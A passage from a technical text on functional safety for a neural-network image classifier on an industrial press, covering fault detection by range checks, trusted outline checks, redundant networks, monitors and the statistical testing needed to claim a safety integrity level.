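The defence that needs the least computation looks for the enormous values produced by bit flips in a number's exponent. Developers run the network without faults and record the smallest and largest activation at each protected point. In service, the program checks every activation at those points against these limits. AlexNet's convolution layers produce about 650,000 values per photograph, so the comparisons add little to the 700 million multiplications.

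Geissler and colleagues set their limits with 143,000 training images. AlexNet's upper limits ranged from 65 to 170 across layers. In the experiment with one flipped bit per image, the limits detected 98.9% of the weight faults and 99.4% of the activation faults that led to a wrong answer.

The program can also try to repair the damage. Geissler and colleagues compared several methods in a harsher test, with bit flips only in the sign and exponent bits. Ten simultaneous weight faults made at least half of the unprotected networks' answers wrong. Setting every out-of-range value to zero reduced the share of wrong answers to about 1% or less. Setting those values to the upper limit instead worked much less well for weight faults in AlexNet, probably because a feature map full of maximum values still distorts the answer.

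Repairing an out-of-range value suits a machine that has to keep running. The press can stop, so an out-of-range value should keep the ram up and make the program reload the weights and recalculate. The program should accept a value only if it lies within the limits, because a test that only rejects values above the limit would miss "not a number" (NaN).

As with the quantisation ranges, glare that was missing from the calibration photographs could push values past the limits without any hardware fault. This would stop the press or, with automatic repair, alter a correct calculation.

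A range check cannot detect faults that keep values within the permitted limits. Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, studied permanent faults of this kind in networks with one- or two-bit values. They fixed one output channel at a time to a permitted value and ran all 10,000 test images. In the worst case, the accuracy of a convolutional network fell by 10.8 percentage points. Running three copies of only the most critical channels could keep the loss within two points, with about 50% more operations for the one-bit network. Running three copies of everything would add 200%.

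### How far to trust fault injection

Most of these experiments flip bits in software, where researchers can choose any weight or activation, and the tools usually treat all of them as equally likely to fail. Tyagi and colleagues used more than 2.6 billion simulated faults in an accelerator's circuits to show that the likelihood varies between layers. Values in slow layers stay on the chip longer, so they are more exposed. In two small networks, values in the last layer were about a hundred times less likely to suffer a fault than those in earlier layers.

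Software tools that estimate the effects of hardware faults also omit the circuits that control the accelerator. Tyagi and colleagues concluded that hardware faults reduce accuracy far more than these tools estimate. Part of that loss comes from crashes, which are less dangerous on the press because the ram stays up when no answer arrives. An assessor would need separate figures for crashes, false rejections and false confirmations.

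Fault test results can depend on both the chip and the fault model. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns that fault rates from programmable chips do not translate directly to packaged accelerators. Bires and colleagues flip one bit at a time and leave faults that affect several bits to more detailed hardware studies. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) selects each value independently with a set probability, so several can fail in the same run.

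The number of injections is becoming less of a problem. The method in *TreeFI* groups values that a bit flip would change by similar amounts, then concentrates injections on groups that are common or hard to predict. For ResNet8, it needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an earlier statistical method. Both used a target error of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence. An error that size can still be too large for a safety calculation. If AlexNet's weight memory has 144,000 FIT, as the lower estimate implies, one percentage point corresponds to 1,440 FIT, more than the whole allowance for SIL 2.

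Fault injection compares a network's outputs under faults with its fault-free outputs, which may themselves be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues used an AlexNet that classified only 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly on working hardware, and they excluded the photographs it misclassified from their fault tests. If the press's network classifies a chipped disc as a good one, two lockstep processors will both output "disc", the repeated multiplications and the checksums will match, and every activation can be within its limits.

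## Checking the classifier's answer with a simpler trusted function

A network can mistake a bracket for a disc even when its hardware is working correctly. To keep the ram up when this happens, the press needs a separate check of the object. Veljanovska and Doran use a small conventional program that measures the object's outline.

### The single protected channel pattern

Dependable systems often have to use data from undependable sources, such as ordinary sensors. In the *single protected channel* pattern, a dependable check examines the data before the system acts on them. For an electrical signal, Doran and Veljanovska mention checks on timing, voltage limits and transmission rate. A signal that fails is unusable, and passing shows only that the signal is plausible. The pattern is older than its use with neural networks, and Armoush (2010) lists it as "Protected Single Channel" in *Design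 Patterns for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*.

When the source is a classifier, the data to check are its answer. The press may act only if the network reports a disc and the trusted function confirms that the outline matches a disc. According to Doran and Veljanovska, in *An Early-Stage Workflow Proposal for the Generation of Safe and Dependable AI Classifiers*, this shifts the focus of dependability from the network to the check.

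The same idea appears in other branches of software engineering. In *Patterns for Building Dependable Systems with Trusted Bases*, Kang and Jackson recommend placing a system's most critical requirements in small, reliable parts, and one of their two examples is a check at the end points of a computation. *Dependability Engineering*, a set of teaching slides, explains that protection systems are simpler than control systems, so engineers can put more effort into validating them. Under IEC 61508-3, a team can review, trace and test a few hundred lines of code and a dozen limits, but it can't do the same for 60 million weights.

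The check also limits the team to arguing that the press never closes on an object with the wrong outline, which is a weaker claim than that it never closes on a wrong object. The press still has only one channel. Walsch (2013), in lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich, classes a protected channel as "one out of one", meaning that no second channel can take over if it fails. The check therefore has to be as dependable as the safety function requires.

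### From a stop sign to a string of letters

Doran and Veljanovska tried the idea on traffic signs. They chose the stop sign because drivers can recognise its octagonal shape even from behind. In their design, an object counts as a stop sign only after the trusted function confirms that it has eight sides. Signs they do not consider safety-critical, such as a parking ban, need no confirmation.

The check has five steps:

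1. A Sobel filter, which runs redundantly to catch hardware faults, marks the edges in the photograph.
2. The program reduces the result to black and white and finds the centroid of the shape, its average position.
3. It measures the distance from the centroid to the edge in every direction, once around the shape. For an octagon, this series of distances has eight peaks, one for each corner.
4. *Symbolic Aggregate Approximation* (SAX), a method for summarising a series of measurements, turns the distances into a short string of letters.
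5. The program compares the string with that of an octagon.

SAX first subtracts the average from every distance and divides the result by the standard deviation, so that a near sign and a distant one give the same series. It then cuts the series into equal segments and replaces each segment's average with a letter. With three letters, values below −0.43 become *a*, values above 0.43 become *c* and the rest become *b*. These limits make the letters equally common if the values follow a normal distribution.

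Here are toy strings for an octagon and a square whose sides are all 100 pixels from the centre. Each string has 16 segments, starting at the middle of a side.

| Shape | Average distance per segment, repeating | After normalisation | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon | 100.6, 104.7 | −0.83, 0.83 | acacacacacacacac |
| Square | 100.6, 109.2, 129.9, 109.2 | −0.98, −0.26, 1.50, −0.26 | abcbabcbabcbabcb |

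The strings differ in 12 of 16 places, so the program rejects the square.

Rotation complicates the comparison. If the octagon turns by 22.5°, the string begins with *c*, so the program has to try every starting point. If it turns by 11.25°, each segment runs from the middle of a side to a corner, all the averages are equal, and the string becomes sixteen *b*s, so a real check needs more segments than this example.

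Doran and Veljanovska say that the results are deterministic and that a developer can explain them fully to an assessor, which is true of the string comparison. Finding the outline in a street photograph is harder because poles, branches and other signs also have edges, and Doran and Veljanovska do not describe how the program picks out the sign's edges. They show the series for one slightly angled stop sign with all eight corners visible, but give no error rate for the check. Their simple version took 1.942 seconds on a desktop computer, almost ten times the press's limit of 200 milliseconds, so a team would have to rewrite it.

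### What the Sobel filter did to AlexNet

To save computation, Doran and Veljanovska took the edge map from AlexNet itself. After training, they overwrote the first of its 96 first-layer filters with Sobel kernels, and neither the accuracy nor the confusion matrix changed substantially. In their 2025 paper, Veljanovska and Doran describe the accuracy as unchanged and the confusion matrices as slightly different. For the press, the difference in the matrices matters more than the overall accuracy, because the same number of errors can include more false confirmations.

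Replacing the first filter did little harm, but replacing some of the others did more. The network's confidence in the class "stop sign" varied substantially depending on which filter was replaced, probably because the later layers had learned to rely on some filters more than others.

The edge map itself may be a bigger problem. An AlexNet filter has three planes, one for each colour, and Doran and Veljanovska describe the replacement as "Sobel-x, Sobel-y, Sobel-x". If this means one kernel per plane, the layer adds the three results. On grey steel, where the colours are equal, the sum is 2Gₓ + Gᵧ, where Gₓ is the change in brightness across the image and Gᵧ is the change down it. An edge with Gₓ = 1 and Gᵧ = −2 gives zero, so it does not appear in the map. On a round disc, this happens at two opposite points on the rim. If the program ignores responses below a third of the strongest, it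 loses about a fifth of the rim.

The usual remedy is to use two filters to calculate Gₓ and Gᵧ separately, then combine the results as √(Gₓ² + Gᵧ²). The clear corners in the published series suggest that it came from an ordinary two-filter edge detector rather than from the single AlexNet filter.

Resolution is also limited. Doran and Veljanovska consider AlexNet's input of 227 by 227 pixels barely acceptable for finding edges reliably, but the first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time and produces a map of only 55 by 55. In a stop sign that almost fills this map, the corners are about 26 positions from the centre and the sides about 24, a difference of about two positions.

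Sharing the filter may not reduce computation. Two ordinary three-by-three Sobel kernels, applied at full resolution to a greyscale version of the photograph, need about 0.9 million multiplications, compared with 1.1 million for the shared filter. A separate edge detector would also let the team avoid splitting AlexNet's first layer between two files.

### A check for the press

SAX suits an octagon better than the press's 80 mm disc. The distances from a disc's centre to its edge are all the same, so their standard deviation is close to zero. Dividing by it during normalisation turns tiny measurement errors into large swings, and the string would consist of random letters. Normalisation also removes the size, so SAX could not distinguish a perfect 60 mm disc from an 80 mm one.

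A simpler check is to leave the distances in millimetres and set limits. Suppose that one pixel covers 0.5 mm of the table and the program measures 720 directions, which are 0.35 mm apart at the rim. An engineer could justify the limits as follows:

| Item | Effect on a radius of 40 mm |
|---|---|
| Camera tilt of up to 10° makes the disc look slightly oval | Up to 0.6 mm shorter |
| An edge can be wrong by one pixel | 0.5 mm either way |
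| Accepted range | 38.9 to 40.5 mm in every direction |
| A chip 2 mm deep | 38.5 mm at most, so the check rejects it |

Every number has a reason that an assessor can question, as does the limit in the temperature cut-out. In AlexNet's coarse edge map, by contrast, one position corresponds to 2 mm, so an error of one position could hide the whole chip.

The press may still stop more often than it would with the network alone. AlexNet might recognise a disc when the gripper covers a quarter of it, but the check can't measure the covered edge. If the team lets the check ignore that part, it could miss a chip there.

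### Where the argument is weak

This pattern can only reject the classifier's answers, not supply new ones. The check prevents an error if AlexNet reports a stop sign and the outline is square, but if AlexNet misses a real stop sign, there is no positive answer to check. Terechko, Fu and colleagues describe the equivalent failure in a car with several driving channels, in a blog post from the chip maker NXP. When the neural network in the main channel overlooks an object, the unit that chooses between channels detects no risk and doesn't switch.

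This suits the workpiece camera but does not help the hand-detection camera, where the dangerous error is missing a hand. A designer could let the trusted function raise the alarm by itself, for example by treating every octagon as a stop sign whatever the network outputs. The function would then be a detector, and the team would have to show how many real signs it finds. This is hardly possible for hands, which can have almost any outline. A conventional light curtain would be a better safeguard for them.

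The class also needs a simple feature that every member has and the dangerous alternatives lack. Octagons and discs have such a feature, but classes like "pedestrian" and "rusty" do not. Even a disc has lookalikes with the right outline, such as a plastic lid 80 mm across or an aluminium disc.

If the outline is enough to exclude every wrong object, the press doesn't need AlexNet for safety, and the team could remove it or keep it only to sort parts. Otherwise, the safety argument depends on AlexNet for the remaining objects, and the team faces all the difficulties of justifying it. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes a similar dilemma for controllers, where simple limits on a network's output can be so restrictive that the system behaves like the limiter and loses the benefit of the network. The pattern is most useful when a wrong shape causes the serious hazard and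 the network makes finer distinctions that affect only quality.

The check's own errors need evidence as well. Buckley and Fernandez (2023), in *Dependability Patterns*, use the name "acceptance test" for a check that judges a result by a predefined criterion. Armoush used simulations to study how such a test's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections affect a system. For the press, the rate of dangerous errors is

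rate of wrong objects × P(network confirms) × P(check confirms, given that the network did).

If a wrong object arrives every hour and the network confirms 0.5% of them, the check may accept at most one in 500 of those confirmed to keep the rate of wrong acceptances to 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1. It is easy to overlook that the last factor applies only to wrong objects the network has already confirmed. Suppose the check accepts 0.1% of all wrong objects, which looks sufficient, but 10% of those the network has confirmed, because they tend to be round. The rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 50 times the limit.

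The network and the check also share a camera. If the camera freezes and keeps sending a photograph of the previous disc, both will confirm a disc that is no longer there. A dirty lens or a failed lamp also affects both, but is more likely to make the check reject good parts. To catch a frozen image, the team could flash a small light at the edge of the table in a changing sequence and check that each photograph shows the expected flash.

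### Two networks that check each other

Alternatively, a second network can replace the outline check, and the system acts only when both networks agree. This arrangement is called "two out of two". If the networks are identical, agreement shows only that the hardware worked, so they have to differ for one to expose the other's mistakes.

Doran and Reif tested this in 2020 on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. They used convolutional networks and simpler fully connected ones, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. Three of their network pairs show the pattern. The independence column gives the product of the two networks' error rates.

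| Pair | Errors of each network alone | Same wrong answer | Both wrong if errors were independent | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 1.60% and 1.51% | 1.12% | 0.024% | 0.73% |
| Two convolutional networks | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.002% | 0.46% |
| One of each | 1.51% and 0.42% | 0.17% | 0.006% | 1.52% |

The published rates imply that the two convolutional networks were both wrong on 24 digits and gave the same wrong answer on 21 of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 0.2 digits, so the actual number is about a hundred times higher. Some digits are hard to read, and networks trained on the same data tend to misread them in the same way.

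Pairing different kinds of network helped a little. The mixed pair had the fewest shared errors, although one of its networks was much worse than either convolutional network. But it only reduced errors from 0.42% for the better network alone to 0.17%, and the pair disagreed on 152 digits. On the press, each disagreement keeps the ram up, and somebody probably has to look at the part.

Adding a second network reduced wrong answers by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.5 compared with the better network of each pair alone. If the two networks failed independently, the factor would be about 60 to 200. TR 5469 recommends diversity in development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors, and calls for evidence that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. The digit results suggest that such evidence will be hard to produce for networks that receive the same photograph as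 input.

Doran and Reif also combined networks by adding their scores and taking the highest total. The two convolutional networks then got 99.63% of the digits right, slightly more than either alone. For a safety function, this is worse than requiring the networks to agree, because every digit gets an answer and 37 of the answers are wrong, compared with 21 when agreement was required. Adding scores makes sense when a system needs an answer every time, but the press doesn't need one.

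They also added the scores of two copies of one network, each trained on half the images. Together, the copies classified 99.57% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images. Doran and Reif considered this approach promising, but it is hard to share their optimism, since the two copies did no better than the single network.

In their most unusual experiment, Doran and Reif took the 11 eights that one network had misread and rotated each through a full circle in one-degree steps. The network recognised every one of them at some angle, and ten of them at about 340°. Rotating a correctly read eight by up to 10° mostly made no difference. A press could classify each photograph at several small angles and keep the ram up if the answers differ. The experiment does not show how many errors that would catch, because Doran and Reif chose the eights after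 they knew the answers were wrong, and in service nothing would indicate which images to rotate or by how much.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest safeguard is to reject the network's low-confidence answers. Doran and Reif measured the gap between the highest and second-highest scores and treated an answer as uncertain if the gap was too small. As they raised the threshold, wrong answers fell only slightly while uncertain ones increased. The threshold's effect also differed between versions of the network, so a press team would have to set it again after retraining.

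Confidence thresholds miss many errors because classifiers often make them with high confidence. TR 5469 warns that these silent failures are common on inputs far from the training data and on inputs with tiny perturbations. It adds that a confidence value needs careful calibration before anyone treats it as a probability. A network is *calibrated* if, for example, 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right.

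One common method of calibration divides all the scores by a constant before softmax. With a constant of 2, the scores 2, 0 and −1 become 1, 0 and −0.5, and the confidence in the first class falls from 84% to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network makes the same mistakes with lower confidence. The constant comes from test photographs and is valid only for similar conditions. Even with perfect calibration, one in a hundred answers given at 99% confidence would be wrong, which is far too many for any SIL target unless another safeguard follows.

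Other methods estimate uncertainty by running several slightly different networks. TR 5469 mentions ensembles, Bayesian neural networks (whose weights are probability distributions rather than fixed numbers) and dropout. With dropout, developers leave it switched on in service, classify the same photograph perhaps 20 times and see how much the answers vary. This takes 20 times as long and uses random numbers in the press, so the team would have to fix the random number sequence to keep the answers reproducible. The digit experiments also show that networks with the same training can agree on a wrong answer.

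### Detecting unfamiliar input

A threshold tests how clearly one class scores above the others, while a detector of unfamiliar input checks whether the photograph resembles the training data at all. Engineers call inputs that don't resemble the training data *out of distribution*. Examples include the square blank under a reflective film and photographs taken under a lamp that slowly yellows over the years.

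Simple limits catch only the most obvious cases. A limit on average brightness would reject a black image but not the film. Detection gets harder as the number of measurements grows, because normal values can occur in unusual combinations. Suppose two units in the network always respond to the training data with the same value, either 1, 5 or 9. If a new photograph produces 1 and 9, the range checks used against hardware faults would pass it because each value is within its range, even though no pair in the training data was similar. A better detector measures the distance from the new pair to the nearest pairs in the training data.

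TR 5469 describes monitors placed on the input, on the output, or on the values inside the network. It accepts monitors that use machine learning, such as a smaller second network that predicts how reliable the main network's answer is. The developers then have to justify how independent the monitor is from the network it watches. They also have to decide which faults the monitor should detect, how those faults show up in service, how to measure the monitor's performance, and what the machine does after an alarm.

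On the press, the last question is easy, since the ram stays up. Measuring the detector's performance is much harder, mainly because of missed alarms. False alarms are easy to count. If the press takes 600 photographs an hour and the detector rejects 1% of ordinary discs, production stops needlessly six times an hour. But the team can test for missed alarms only with objects it has thought of, such as spanners, lids and film, and a good result on those is little evidence of how the detector will handle an object nobody expected. An unfamiliar-input detector is therefore worth having as an extra layer, but a team would struggle to give it a credible failure rate. The outline check has an advantage here because it rejects a square blank for its corners, even if nobody has ever photographed one under film.

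### Supervisors that limit the action

A *supervisor* limits what the machine can do with the network's answer, rather than judging the answer itself. TR 5469 also calls this a safety cage. On the press, the controller could lower the ram slowly and with little force until it reaches the height of a 10 mm disc, and stop it if it meets resistance earlier. This needs no camera, so it still works when the image is frozen, and it catches upright brackets and most spanners. It misses a flat square blank of the right thickness, but the outline check would reject that because it measures shape instead of height.

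A limit for a moving machine has to allow for momentum. A robot arm that moves at 1 m/s, needs 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² travels 0.1 m before braking and another 0.1 m before it stops, 0.3 seconds after the alarm. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m. The supervisor therefore has to act while the arm and the person are still at least 0.68 m apart. TR 5469 refers to *barrier functions*, a method from control theory that generalises this reasoning. A barrier function defines a region that the machine can always stay inside, and the supervisor overrides any command that would take the machine out of it.

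*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) applies the principle to a robot arm whose controller learned by trial and error. The controller chooses actions at a low frequency, and a conventional program checks the planned path at a high frequency to ensure that the robot has stopped completely before any collision with a person. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a safety layer that restricts the actions of any general-purpose robot controller, so that developers don't need a new safety layer for each task. In both cases, the guarantee depends on knowing where the people and obstacles are. If a neural network supplies that information and overlooks somebody, the guarantee doesn't cover that person.

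The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich combined several of these safeguards for the Japanese company Hitachi. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that carries a cube to a target while a worker enters its space in different ways. A network trained by trial and error plans the movement. The institute went through a list of general AI risk factors and chose a countermeasure for each relevant one, either to protect the network, monitor it or check its results. It built these countermeasures into an "AI Safety Envelope" around the network. The project ran from August 2024 to March 2025, according to the German project page, *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026).

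The institute ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many with the cube at its target. Every countermeasure raised the share of safe outcomes, and using all of them together raised it more than any one alone. This supports combining different safeguards, but the project page gives no percentages, so readers can't tell whether the remaining risk would be low enough for any SIL. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper written with a researcher from Hitachi, also reports that countermeasures chosen by this method were effective in simulation.

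The envelope sometimes stopped the robot in scenarios that the network would have completed safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS judged the loss of productivity acceptable. A press team would have to make the same decision about every check it adds, because each one causes some needless stops. Operators who must clear a stop every few minutes may start looking for ways around the check, so the team should set a limit for needless stops as well as the limit for dangerous errors.

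## How much testing a safety integrity level needs

The press's safety function now consists of the network, the outline check and the code that keeps the ram up. To claim a SIL for it, the team has to show how rarely the whole function fails dangerously. The most direct way is to test it many times and count the failures.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each test fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a long perfect record would be very unlikely, so such a record is evidence that p is low. To turn this into a limit, the team chooses a confidence C, such as 95%, and finds the p at which a perfect record has a chance of only 1 − C:

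(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n).

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit p on the failure probability at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, just below 1 in 100. For a large number of tests n, the limit is close to 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. Supporting a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

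For a function that works continuously, the team counts hours instead of tests. At a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is exp(−λT), which gives the same factor of 3. Showing that the rate is below one failure per million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the amount of testing needed for the upper limit of each SIL. The last column converts the hours at 95% confidence into years on one machine.

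| Level | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% | Years on one machine, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million | 34,200 |

The 95% confidence level describes the testing method. If the true probability of failure were 1 in 100, about one team in twenty would still pass all 300 tests by luck.

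The test record is still useful after a failure, but the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and to 6.3/n after a second failure. The team has to fix the number of tests in advance, because if it keeps testing until the figures look good, the limit will be wrong more than 5% of the time. If the team retrains the network to remove a failure, the test count starts again from zero.

### From wrong images to dangerous failures

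A good image classifier may well pass 30 tests in a row, but it falls far short of the required hours of operation without failure. The better of Doran and Reif's two convolutional networks misread 0.42% of the test digits. At ten images a second, that error rate would produce about 150 wrong answers an hour, with the first after 24 seconds on average.

A wrong answer can be a dangerous failure of the safety function only if a wrong object is on the table when the press acts on that answer. The press acts on one answer per stroke, and most wrong answers would reject a good disc, which is safe. Suppose the press handles 600 parts an hour, a wrong object arrives once in an eight-hour shift, and the network confirms 0.42% of wrong objects too, although in practice this rate could be quite different.

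| Event | Per hour |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers at ten images a second | 151 |
| Wrong answers when the press has to decide | 2.5 |
| Wrong objects that the network confirms | 0.0005 |
| Upper limit for SIL 1 | 0.00001 |

The third row amounts to one wrong confirmation in 79 days of continuous running. That rate is still about 50 times the limit, so the outline check has to stop at least 98% of the objects that the network wrongly confirms.

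The same reasoning shortens the tests. Nearly all of the 300,000 hours for SIL 1 would pass with good discs on the table, which can't be used to measure dangerous errors. The team can instead put wrong objects there on purpose. If a wrong object arrives once every eight hours in operation, the function meets the SIL 1 limit if it fails for at most one wrong object in 12,500. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 37,500 trials without a failure. At 30 seconds each, the trials take 13 days instead of 34 years. SIL 2 would take 375,000 trials and about 130 days.

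The number of trials needed depends on how often wrong objects arrive. If they turn out to arrive once an hour, the team needs eight times as many trials. It also needs tens of thousands of wrong objects that differ from each other in the way that future ones will.

### What IEC 61508 allows

The SIL targets apply to whole safety functions. Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that IEC 61508 sets no such targets for software. A developer can therefore follow the recommended techniques for a SIL and never measure how often the software fails.

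Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd. If the function may fail only once in 1,000 demands, its software may not fail more often than that, so the software has a reliability requirement whether or not the standard states one. They believe developers should routinely demonstrate that the software meets this requirement, but know of very few cases in which anyone has done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

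The standard's low-demand target also describes a different kind of failure from a classifier's. As *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains, the average probability of failure on demand mainly measures the fraction of time that hardware is unavailable. If a relay fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and is inspected once a year, each failure lasts half a year on average, so the average probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2, or about 0.004. More frequent inspections lower this figure, but they don't make a classifier less likely to fail, because its faults are present from the start and remain until someone changes the weights.

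Annex D in Part 7 of the standard covers statistical testing. It offers "initial guidelines" for judging existing software by its record in operation and restricts their use to people competent in statistics. Ladkin and Littlewood, who discuss the annex in detail, find it sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors have told Ladkin that many developers simply apply it to the operating hours they have collected and conclude that their software is good enough for SIL 2 or higher.

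Annex D describes four tests. Jones (2022) quotes one condition on the data for each in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Two tests need data with the same distribution as in operation. The third needs inputs spread evenly over everything the program could receive, and the fourth has to exercise each property of the program with equal probability.

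The derivation above needs test inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as future inputs, whether or not that distribution is even. Ladkin and Littlewood require the same. *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved*, a paper from the consultancy exida, treats an even spread as a requirement for the annex's sample sizes, and reports simulations in which the stated confidence did not hold without it. An even spread makes no sense for photographs, because if every combination of pixel values were equally likely, practically every test image would be random noise. The press team should therefore use the tests based on operating conditions.

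The next edition may explain this better. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revised Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples. The draft scope of Part 1, published by BSI, covers Class II AI software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is also still a draft. According to a note in the scope, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs AI software of any class.

### Conditions behind the bound

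Ladkin and Littlewood require a program whose answer depends only on the current input, or one that returns to a known state before each demand. A fixed network meets this condition better than most software does. They describe a Linux kernel that keeps some data from the previous run because it deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, as a source of random numbers. The press's network keeps nothing from earlier inputs, but its camera might. With automatic exposure, a bright part can affect the next photograph, so the team should fix the exposure or reset it before every stroke. If the controller combines several photographs, the whole sequence from one stroke counts as a single input.

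The team also has to notice every failure, including any that another event hides. For example, when the outline check rejects a bracket that the network confirmed, the complete function worked but the network failed. To get a figure for the network as well, the team has to record both answers.

#### Correlated images

Suppose the team tests the function on 3,000 photographs, 30 each of 100 wrong objects, and sees no failure. If the 3,000 results were independent, the team could conclude that the failure probability is below 0.1%. But photographs of one object taken within three seconds are nearly identical, and the network will usually get all of them right or all of them wrong. If it always did, the team would have run only 100 independent tests and could conclude only that the failure probability is below 3%.

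Most real cases lie in between. A common way to estimate the equivalent number of independent photographs is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of photographs per object and r is the correlation between results for the same object. With m = 30 and r = 0.5, the 3,000 photographs count as about 190 independent ones, and the limit is about 1.5%. The team can avoid the problem by counting objects instead of photographs and by varying the day, the lighting and the supplier as well.

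#### Changed conditions

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of future inputs be identical to the tested one, not merely similar. In their example, a particular input switches the software into a hidden maintenance mode, in which its normal function fails. The supplier's operating records don't contain this input, but a new customer's machine occasionally sends it. The software therefore fails repeatedly, although the inputs otherwise match the records.

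They also describe a developer who had assured the assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A press could have a similar hidden dependency, such as on a lamp that flickers when a nearby welding machine starts.

A simple formula shows how much such surprises matter. If a share w of future wrong objects comes from outside the tested conditions, and the function might fail on all of them, the limit rises from p to

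(1 − w) × p + w.

After 3,000 perfect trials, p is 0.1%. If one wrong object in 1,000 is of an untested kind, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The SIL 1 target allows one failure in 12,500, so objects of untested kinds could use up the whole allowance if they made up one wrong object in 12,500. Tests on familiar objects can't show that untested kinds are rarer than that.

Ladkin and Littlewood seem too strict in one respect. They discuss a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and argue that those records would count only if exactly the same sequences of inputs occurred again. No photograph occurs twice, so by this standard nobody could test an image classifier statistically. Statistical testing needs a random sample, which operating records seldom provide, but the sample doesn't have to contain the items that come later, just as a poll doesn't have to question every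 voter.

Sometimes the team will want to change the distribution deliberately. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 suggests testing rare, high-impact events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. Setting a separate limit for each kind of wrong object requires more tests. With ten kinds, the team could use 99.5% confidence for each, so that all ten limits hold together with at least 95% confidence. To show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 for every kind, it would need about 5,300 objects of each.

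#### Reused test sets

Suppose a team trains 20 networks that each fail on one wrong object in 1,000, and tests each on 3,000 new objects. Each network has a 5% chance of a perfect score, so there is a 64% chance that at least one gets it. If the team reports only that network, the test will seem to prove a lower failure probability than the network really has.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the European aviation safety agency and the company Daedalean, allows a team to test several models on one test set, but only under careful control. One way is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the 20 networks. Each network then has to pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes about 6,000 tests instead of 3,000. This works if the team has finished all 20 networks before it sees any results.

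### Bayesian reliability assessment

The zero-failure bound uses only the test results, while Bayesian assessment also uses what the team knew before testing. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a statement of how likely different failure probabilities are, and updates it after the tests.

The simplest prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n tests without failure, the confidence that the true value is below p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, practically the same as before. This prior also justifies reading 95% confidence as a 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, as Ladkin and Littlewood do. But an assessor rarely has a good reason for choosing this or any other complete prior distribution.

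*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only part of the prior, such as "I am 70% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000." Of all the complete priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the worst result.

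For example, the team wants to claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst prior, the favourable 70% sits exactly at 1 in 10,000, and the other 30% lies just above 1 in 1,000, where failures are hardest to notice in tests. With a general prior confidence θ, the confidence in the claim after n perfect tests is at least

θ(0.9999)ⁿ / [θ(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.999)ⁿ].

| Prior confidence in at most 1 in 10,000 | Perfect tests for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 1,000 |
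|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 70% | 2,330 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

A strong prior removes the need for most of the testing, but with a prior of 50% or less, the team needs more than the 3,000 tests that the zero-failure bound requires. The amount of testing therefore depends on whether an assessor accepts the strong prior.

Zhao and colleagues want to derive it from the way developers build the network. They define its *generalisation error* as the total probability, in operation, of all inputs that it classifies wrongly:

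G = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × [1 if the answer for x is wrong, otherwise 0].

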